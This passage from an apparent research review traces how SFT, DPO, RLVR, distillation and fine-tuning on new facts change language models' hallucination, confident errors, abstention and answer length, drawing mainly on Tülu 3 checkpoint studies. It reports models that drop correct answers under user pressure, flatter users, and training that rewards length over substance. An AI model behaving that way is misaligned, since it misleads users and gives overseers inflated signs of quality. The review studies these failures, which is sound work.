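A few developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so anyone can ask every version the same questions and see where errors increase. The most useful example is Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on about 354,000 preference pairs, then RLVR on mathematics and on precise instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The institute released the model after each step, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

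Tests of these checkpoints keep the base model fixed, which comparisons between companies' products can't do. They also come close to the test missing from the controlled experiments, because Tülu 3's RLVR tasks contained no trivia and researchers have tested the model on trivia before and after that stage. But every stage changes the data, the training objective and the amount of training together, so researchers can trace a rise in hallucination to a stage without knowing which of these changes caused it.

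### Confident errors in Tülu 3

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested each checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers people, places and works of varying fame, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. The model generated the most probable next token at each step, and a program compared each answer with a list of accepted names.

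The researchers mainly wanted to know how often the model was wrong when it was confident. If an answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, they define its confidence as

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token name with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 scores about 0.956, just above their threshold of 0.95. Without the root, long names would score lower than short ones simply because they have more tokens. The last two rows of the table are explained below.

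| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Confident right answers, of all questions | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Wrong, of all confident answers | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| Entropy of the first token | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |

Confident errors rose by 789 in total. SFT added 25% of the rise, DPO 46% and RLVR 29%. SFT caused the largest proportional increase, multiplying the number of confident errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR.

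Confident right answers became more common too. The final model gives about 4.2 times as many confident answers as the base model, and each is about 3.3 times as likely to be wrong. The 13% error rate for answers with at least 95% confidence is somewhat less bad than it looks, because confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token name with a mean of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.95³, or 86%.

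Length can distort this measure in another way. A full sentence contains words such as "the" or "official" that the model could easily have replaced, and these lower the average even if the model is sure of the fact. Huang and colleagues therefore asked for "only the entity name", and report that Tülu 3's answers stayed within 0.2 tokens of 3.2 at every stage. That is roughly true of the three trained versions, which averaged 3.0 to 3.5 tokens, but the base model averaged about 2.5. Length is therefore better controlled for the DPO and RLVR steps than for SFT.

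As a further check, they measured the entropy of the first token, which the length of the answer can't affect. This entropy is zero if the model is certain how its answer will begin, and grows as the model spreads probability over more options. It fell at every stage, with about half of the fall at SFT and only an eighth at RLVR.

The same researchers also tested Zephyr, an older model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023), but the results add little to the evidence from Tülu 3. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is an artefact, because the SFT version answered in sentences of about 10 to 12 tokens. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The DPO version's answers were longer still, so their first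 token may be only a word like "The", and the model's certainty about that word tells us little about its certainty about the fact.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports inconsistent figures, so its exact counts need some caution. For the Llama 3.1 base model on the same questions, it gives 63 confident errors in one place, 38 in another and 23 in a third. Its figures also conflict on whether Meta's own post-training raised or lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of the main result is consistent, though. In five pairs of base and released models, the released version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as falsehoods.

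Prompt format also matters more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They gave released models the questions with and without the usual chat formatting, and concluded that the models' weights explain most of the overconfidence. But for Llama 3 8B, removing the formatting cut confident errors from 637 to 108. The base model made 18, so about 85% of the increase disappeared. The plain prompt also left out the worked examples that the base models received, so the comparison isn't clean. In Tülu 3, any change of format would most likely come between the base model and SFT, which is another reason to trust the results for the later steps more.

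### The number of wrong answers hardly changed

Confident errors can rise without a factuality regression as defined here. A wrong name reads the same to chatbot users whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 96%, because they don't see these probabilities. The total number of wrong answers matters to them, and the developers' own tests suggest that it hardly changed. Lambert and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model answered 29.3% of PopQA questions correctly after SFT, 29.3% after DPO and 29.1% after RLVR. The largest model was about as stable (55.7%, 55.4% and 55.5%). The 70-billion-parameter model lost about two percentage points at DPO and then stayed level.

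DPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1 in the smallest model and from 55.7 to 67.9 in the middle one, and RLVR then lowered it by about a point or less. Tülu 3's factual knowledge therefore seems to have stayed roughly the same from SFT onwards, while its confidence in its answers, including the wrong ones, increased greatly.

This harms any system that uses token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person for checking. It could explain a regression like o3's only if the extra certainty also made the model answer questions it used to decline.

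### Who labelled the preference pairs

DPO added more confident errors than any other training stage. It is a form of preference tuning, which is where rater exploitation should appear, and Huang and colleagues partly blame human preferences for assertive answers. But in the two model lines they traced stage by stage, the preference labels did not come from human raters.

Zephyr's pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored every answer on criteria that included honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the other three. Tunstall and colleagues say the method "requires no human annotation".

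Lambert and colleagues describe Tülu 3's preference data as synthetic. They collected answers from their own SFT model and other models, then labelled them with an extended version of the UltraFeedback method. However, some of the prompts came from real users and volunteers, and people wrote some of the answers the model imitated during SFT.

The rise at the DPO stage therefore shows that confident errors can increase without human raters. It isn't evidence about the effect of human raters, since the same stage with human labels might have produced as many confident errors or more. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so GPT-4's scores may also reflect the preferences of its own raters, which a test of Zephyr's checkpoints can't detect.

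The labels may not even be the main problem. For a single pair, the DPO loss is

−ln σ(βΔ)

where Δ is how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. A larger Δ always lowers the loss, however large Δ already is. Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart even if the model knows nothing that would justify choosing between them. The formula doesn't prove that this pressure will spread to questions outside the training data, so Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that caps βΔ, with a lower cap where the starting model is less certain.

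They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs with each version. One pass of ordinary DPO barely changed the number of confident errors (1,615 before, 1,630 after). After eight passes, the number had risen to 2,409 and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy was 47.6%. The labels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how strongly training pushed the model to fit them. Eight passes is a lot, however. Tunstall and colleagues used three for the final Zephyr model, and at three passes the cap reduced confident errors by only about 15%.

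### Stated refusals

A different test of the same Tülu 3 checkpoints gives more favourable results for DPO. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. There are six reasons not to answer: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

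Llama 3.1 8B classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The broad definition of abstention includes asking for the dog's weight, correcting a false assumption, and adding a serious caveat. The table shows how often each checkpoint abstained when it should have, and how often it answered answerable questions correctly.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
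|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters: abstained when it should | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 8 billion parameters: accuracy | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| 70 billion parameters: abstained when it should | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 70 billion parameters: accuracy | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

SFT and DPO improved abstention for most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing context, for which abstention dropped sharply after SFT. This drop probably explains why the smaller model's average did not improve at that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few prompts with missing context.

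RLVR then lowered abstention in both model sizes. The paper emphasizes this result, but the average fell by only one or two percentage points, and an imperfect judge scored a single set of sampled responses. The result is more believable because it agrees with the controlled RLVR runs, where abstention fell much more, and with the same benchmark's results for models trained on reasoning traces.

Part of the improvement at SFT and DPO came from direct practice. Tülu 3's training data for those stages include about 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench contains test questions from the same collection. The RLVR tasks, by contrast, rewarded correct solutions and following instructions. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that models refused faulty maths problems when training rewarded refusals and stopped refusing when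 it did not.

DPO thus made Tülu 3 more likely to abstain and also more confident in its wrong answers. These results are compatible because the two tests use different kinds of questions. Every PopQA question has an answer, while the AbstentionBench questions that call for abstention are usually flawed. A model can get better at detecting a false premise, such as a leopard having wings, without getting better at detecting when it can't correctly name the director of an obscure film. Huang and colleagues also asked for a name and nothing else, which strongly discouraged answers like "I'm not sure."

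Token probability is also a poor guide to the certainty a model expresses. In one test, Huang and colleagues took correct answers that Tülu 3's DPO version had given with at least 95% confidence. They then prompted it to review each answer and either correct it or reply "I do not know" if it found any error or uncertainty. The model kept only 1.9% of the answers. A high probability or a readiness to abstain therefore doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

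### Flattery and factual error rise at different stages

If a habit of seeking approval caused both flattery and factual errors, we would expect both to increase at the same training stages. Two studies from October 2026 trace flattery through training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model lines, including the smallest Tülu 3, and found two kinds of flattery with different origins.

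The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Base models already shift towards the suggested answer, and shift further when it comes from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is giving way when the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but trained models often dropped theirs. In Tülu 3, giving way was worst after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, another open model, it increased at every stage.

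A model that strongly prefers its own answer changes it less often under the same pressure, so higher confidence alone can look like resistance to flattery. To control for this, Yao and colleagues compared checkpoints on questions where they preferred their own answer over the alternative by a similar margin. The improvement at Tülu 3's DPO stage therefore can't be explained by higher confidence alone.

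The stage that added the most confident errors to Tülu 3 also made the model less likely to give in to an objection. This is fairly good evidence that the two problems did not share a cause at that stage. SFT made both problems worse. Many of Tülu 3's SFT examples came from other models, so the model may have learned from them to apologize whenever a user objects, but Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training was responsible.

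Their results also cast some doubt on the effect of RLVR. In Tülu 3, the lead of the model's own answer grew during SFT and DPO but did not change between DPO and the final model, whereas Huang and colleagues found that confidence kept rising during RLVR. The results may differ because one test had the model choose a letter and the other had it write a name. Still, the evidence that RLVR contributes to the rise looks weaker than the evidence for SFT or DPO.

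In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, a separate team, Huang and Cai (2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They showed the model a short account of something a person had done, wrote the model's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and then had the user disagree. To allow for models that change their verdict anyway, they subtracted the rate of change after a neutral remark from the rate after disagreement.

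In most lines, models already gave way to pressure before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the excess rate jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. Post-training then moved the rate up or down, typically by about 11 points. The results from before post-training seem to conflict with the finding that base models keep their answers. The explanation is probably that models keep their own factual answers more often than moral verdicts somebody else wrote for them, and that naming the opposite verdict is stronger pressure than asking "Are you sure?" Neither study finds that flattery usually begins with preference tuning.

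Both measure only whether a model changes its answer, so they would not detect a model becoming more flattering in other ways, such as by praising bad ideas.

### Each stage acts on the last one's output

The shares of 25%, 46% and 29% describe one pipeline with its stages in one order. The effects of the stages depend on each other, so the same shares may not hold elsewhere. When Tunstall and colleagues tried DPO on a base model that had skipped SFT, the model learned nothing useful from the preference data, so DPO's effect in Zephyr can't be measured without SFT. The dependence is even more direct in Tülu 3, where the SFT model wrote some of the answers in the preference pairs.

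A stage's place in the training order can also make it look better or worse than it is. Based on the counts in *The Alignment Paradox*, about 12% of the confident answers that SFT added were wrong, compared with 17% for DPO and 24% for RLVR. These are net figures, since some answers also changed. RLVR appears the least reliable by this measure, but any stage that raised confidence in all answers might look bad if it came last. The answers most likely to be right would tend to cross the 95% threshold first, leaving more doubtful ones for the last stage.

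Huang and Cai offer some evidence on how much the training route matters. They recorded which accounts made each model give way most, and tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicted this pattern in the released model, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already predicted. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%.

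Models trained from the same base model can differ greatly. On one account, a user's disagreement raised the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, the chance rose from 49% to 60%. So two models with similar average scores can fail on quite different questions, and the same could easily be true of hallucination.

The effects of reinforcement learning also depended on the training that came before it. The developers of OLMo 3 7B applied it directly to the base model in five versions. For these, using the base model's pattern to predict the result still removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. For the two versions that went through SFT and DPO first, it removed less than 10%, and most of the change had happened before reinforcement learning began. These figures concern flattery, but they are a reason not to assume that Tülu 3's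 results apply to models trained in a different sequence. An RLVR stage that adds 231 confident errors after DPO might add many more, or hardly any, straight after pretraining.

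## Evidence on distillation and new training data

Tülu 3's confident errors rose about fourfold during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model only to imitate example answers. This suggests imitation can increase hallucination even without a human or automated grader.

### Copying a better-informed teacher

Suppose a teacher model can correctly answer 90 of 100 questions and responds "I don't know" to the other 10. A student model can correctly answer 40 of those 90 and abstains on the other 60. A developer then trains the student on the teacher's responses to other questions of the same kind. For every 60 questions that the student can't answer correctly, the training examples contain about 50 answers and 10 abstentions, so the student learns to answer five out of six such questions instead of abstaining.

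| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Student before training | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Student after copying the teacher's habit of answering | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The teacher's statements were all true and the student has forgotten nothing, but the student has learned when to answer from a model that knew more, so it guesses when it doesn't know. In practice, some of those guesses would be right. A teacher that knew less than its student would teach it the opposite, to withhold answers it knew. The idea is several years old, and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Leo Gao and John Schulman, among others.

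Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study a case in which the teacher and student are identical except that the teacher also sees extra material, such as a correct solution. They prove that if this material helps the teacher, the teacher's success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence. The student's best estimate from the question alone is its own success rate.

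In their experiments, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 89.7% to 97.2% after one form of this training. Its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. The same thing happened in all eight combinations of model, task and training method for which they report both figures. The students became more certain, but they were even more overconfident before distillation, so the claim that distillation traps models in overconfidence is too strong. With a second training method, the gap was 12.9 points, and it almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts.

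The form of the teacher's signal also affects the student's confidence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students trained only on a teacher's top choice were generally more confident than the teacher, except with the largest teachers. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities matched the teacher where they were confident and were often underconfident elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers is closer to the first method, since the text shows what the teacher chose but usually not how likely the alternatives were.

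### Lost knowledge and lost caution

The student in the table gave more wrong answers because it abstained less often. Training can also increase wrong answers by damaging a model's knowledge. If the same student had ended with 25 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 60 abstentions, it would still abstain on the same questions as before, but it would get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

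Researchers can test whether a new model has become less cautious or has lost knowledge by giving it and its predecessor the same questions twice, once allowing "I don't know" and once requiring an answer. If the two models are equally accurate when they must answer, but the new one abstains less when it has the choice, it has become less cautious. Lower accuracy when answers are required means the new model has lost knowledge, or at least the ability to retrieve it.

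Published studies rarely run both versions, but ordinary accuracy is still informative because guessing more often should not by itself reduce the number of right answers.

### Reasoning models made in three ways

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways developers train reasoning models: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and only distilling a stronger reasoning model. It tested 12 such models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Each row gives accuracy for the comparison model, then for the reasoning model.

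| Recipe | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
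| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
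| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning improved on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. All three trained with only reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and two of them also got worse on SimpleQA. Each model trained with only distillation lost accuracy on at least one test, and the models' average scores across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that either method alone increases hallucination, while combining them reduces it.

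These figures don't measure hallucination directly, because they don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Some failures contained no answer, including one SimpleQA example from DeepMath-Zero. The model got stuck in loops in 14.7% of its TriviaQA failures, but these loops account for at most about 10 of the 20 points it lost on that benchmark. The rest of the drop may reflect poorer recall, more abstention or further trouble with the answer format.

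The comparisons are also uneven. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, so it shows the effect of reasoning rather than of a training recipe. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that switching reasoning on helped models recall facts, even for simple questions that needed no step-by-step deduction. The full-recipe models also come from different developers and were trained on different data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves and could not control for these differences. The ranking of the three recipes is therefore tentative. The evidence that distillation can hurt factual accuracy is firmer, because the distilled models are the same size as the ones they started from.

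A model that becomes less accurate after distillation has not necessarily lost the facts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that student models answered correctly before distillation but missed afterwards. On reasoning tasks, some students reached a correct intermediate answer, began to recheck it and then switched to a wrong one. When the teacher models continued from the same text, they kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. The students had apparently learned to recheck answers, but not to do it well. This fits a hypothesis in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) that a central benefit of imitating long reasoning is learning its structure rather than the particular facts in it.

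### Reasoning traces and abstention

The clearest case of lost caution comes from AbstentionBench, the set of mostly flawed or unanswerable questions used to test Tülu 3. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
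| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

The reported average fall in abstention of 24% is in percentage points. The two models' abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 points, which in relative terms is about 30% and 39%. Most of the models in the study rarely abstained on questions that had an answer, so the fall does not look like a useful correction of excessive caution.

The developers of both reasoning models fine-tuned them on written reasoning traces. Imitation of these traces is what separates each model from its ordinary counterpart, so the result is direct evidence about imitation and, at most, indirect evidence about rewards. People often cite it as evidence against reinforcement learning, and Kirichenko and colleagues themselves suspect that the cause is a reward that favours definite answers.

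Reinforcement learning could plausibly have affected R1-Distill indirectly, because DeepSeek used it to train the teacher model, R1. *Distillation Traps and Guards* argues that rewards make teachers overconfident and that students inherit this overconfidence, mostly on questions that require recalling facts. But the RLVR stage in Tülu 3 lowered abstention by only one or two points on the same benchmark. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, abstained 66% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Neither comparison is conclusive, because RLVR was a small part of Tülu 3's training, and o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways.

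A gap in knowledge between teacher and student doesn't explain the fall well either. Many AbstentionBench questions leave out a fact that no model could know, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine, so R1 has no advantage over Llama on them. More likely, the students learned to give a definite answer because the reasoning traces nearly always ended in one.

When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their judge the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. Part of this may be an artefact, because the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" before s1.1's reply, which may have discouraged the model from saying that the question was flawed.

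### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

New training data can cause a regression even if every example is true, as an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues established. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of factual questions, 170 times each with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

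The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, they did little harm. As the model finally learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

where accuracy is in percentage points. In a set that is half unknown, learning the unknown half therefore costs about 4 points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the training data.

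Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". After full training, this model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 34% of all the questions right and 21% wrong, while the model trained on the real answers got 39% right and 61% wrong. Changing the examples removed about two thirds of the false answers and lowered accuracy by 4 or 5 points. This supports the imitation account, because examples that match a student's own knowledge can teach it when to abstain.

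They interpreted the harm as a learned habit of answering without the relevant knowledge. A later study by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favours another cause. It reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models. In the main run, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Training only on known facts caused no such fall.

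To find the cause, the researchers taught the model facts about invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the cause were a learned habit of guessing or a lack of storage space, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy by similar amounts. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with realistic names and by 2.1 with codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. Names that mixed the two had intermediate effects.

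Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones stored under similar internal representations. If a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, roughly in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names. Facts it held only weakly are the easiest to overturn.

This is good evidence about lost knowledge, but it doesn't refute the idea that models lose caution through imitation. All the test questions were about facts the model had known, and a greater readiness to guess should not change its answers to those. The tests didn't measure whether the model became less willing to say "I don't know" about facts it had never known.

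One of their remedies is itself a form of distillation. They saved a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then penalized the model for moving away from that copy's predictions while it learned new facts. This reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2. Copying was safe because the saved copy, acting as teacher, had no knowledge that the student lacked. The effect is also smaller with ordinary data. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below where it started.

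Models probably still hold some of the knowledge they appear to have lost. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and taught a model the birth year, death year, university and subject of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions. When every question of one type, such as university, was about an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on other types fell too. A small amount of unfamiliar material did more harm on its own than when mixed with familiar examples of the same type.

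Putting familiar examples at the end of training largely repaired the damage, while mixing them throughout the data worked less well. The repair extended even to types of fact the added examples did not cover. Examples about universities can't supply a missing birth year, so the model must have kept much of that information but failed to retrieve it. Dang and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name in the question, and familiar ones reversed this. Two models trained on the same facts in a different order could therefore hallucinate at different rates.

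### Synthetic text and mathematics

Developers increasingly add model-written text, mathematics and code to training data before post-training begins. Synthetic text can carry the errors of the model that wrote it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4, which relied on such text, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination. Synthetic text can, however, be grounded in real sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model whose developers base each fact it should memorize on a real Wikipedia passage. They expect this to cause fewer fabrications than unverified synthetic text or ordinary web pages would.

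Distillation can also favour reasoning over factual recall when it is used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, curated set of texts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same texts with and without guidance from a 7-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities. In the standard version, guidance raised the model's score on school mathematics from 40.4% to 57.8% but lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 56.7% to 53.9%.

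The teacher's next-word predictions were much more confident in mathematics than in general web text. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts for which the teacher's predictions were most confident, but only 5% of those for which they were least confident. The teacher provided only a weak training signal for most of the remaining facts. For the hardest of them, the signal towards the right word was about half as strong as in ordinary training.

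The distilled model had learned facts more slowly rather than forgotten them. After identical post-training, the TriviaQA gap had halved, and with a 13-billion-parameter teacher it had reversed, partly because the ordinary model's score fell more during post-training. He and colleagues kept the mix of texts fixed, so they did not test what happens when developers add more mathematics or code. Adding more would presumably leave less room for facts, but a model that has learned fewer facts hallucinates more only if it still answers questions about the facts it lacks.

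### Does model size explain it?

Developers often distil large models into small ones, so a distilled model may do badly simply because it is small. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of parameters among open models. In *KGHaluBench*, which asks models to describe people, places and other subjects, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to show a basic grasp of the subject 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for large commercial models. The gap was much smaller for detailed facts about those subjects.

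Size has much less effect on caution. In tests by Jackson and colleagues, larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, which were calculated without correct answers. On AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained in 66%, 64% and 68% of the cases where they should have. The contrast between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, both small models, also suggests that size has less effect on caution.

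Size can't explain the falls in R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, because each has the same number of parameters as the model it came from, but it may affect how much damage distillation does. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points in the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters and by 2.0 in the one with 70 billion. Smaller students also know less, so they give more false answers when they copy a teacher. If the student in the first example had known 70 answers instead of 40, copying the same teacher would have produced 20 false answers instead of 50. To separate the effects of size and distillation in commercial products, one should compare a new small model with the previous small model, not with the larger one released beside it.

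## Evidence on answer length

A new model can produce more falsehoods than its predecessor just by writing longer answers. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false and errors are independent. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one falsehood is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for ten claims and 64% for twenty, although the model is no less accurate per claim. If the developer halved the error rate to 2.5% but the answers doubled from ten claims to twenty, about 40% of them would still contain a falsehood.

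Real errors probably cluster on difficult topics, so fewer answers would contain an error than the formula predicts. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors per answer, which rises from 0.5 to 1 in the first example.

### Why later claims may be worse

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of correct claims was 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word biographies contain more than eight times as many errors as the 100-word ones. They would contain five times as many if accuracy had stayed the same.

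They tested three possible reasons:

- Early errors might cause later ones. When the researchers put a mistake into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was no less accurate (91.2% correct, against 90.8% without the mistake).
- A long text might be harder to continue accurately. But a 200-word section on the person's career was about 92% correct whether a short or a long section came before it.
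- The model might run out of facts it knows well. Biographies that covered two topics in 200 words each were 2 to 3 points more accurate than biographies that spent 400 words on one topic.

The third explanation fits best, though the experiment covers only one model and the effect is modest. The effect would presumably be larger for a model that knows less. Under this explanation, longer answers draw on weaker knowledge, so length could still be the cause when errors per claim rise.

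### Where the pressure for length comes from

Users are slightly more likely to vote for longer answers when other factors are held constant. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. They adjusted for formatting, vocabulary, readability and which models were competing. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 52% chance in an otherwise even contest. Among shorter answers, the odds were 44.6% higher, equivalent to a 59% chance. Bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) were more strongly associated with winning than length was overall.

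Zilinskas and colleagues warn that these links are not causal, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Their adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but did not clearly make the ranking agree better with independent tests of ability. A developer who wanted to climb the unadjusted ranking would still have some reason to train a model to give longer, bolder answers.

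Preference training can then amplify this slight bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three preference datasets. In the dataset with human labels, people had chosen the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

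Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did not help (48%), so the judges weren't just favoring longer answers. Balancing the training data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, sometimes worked. On technical questions, it produced answers shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary training. On the dataset with human labels, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance.

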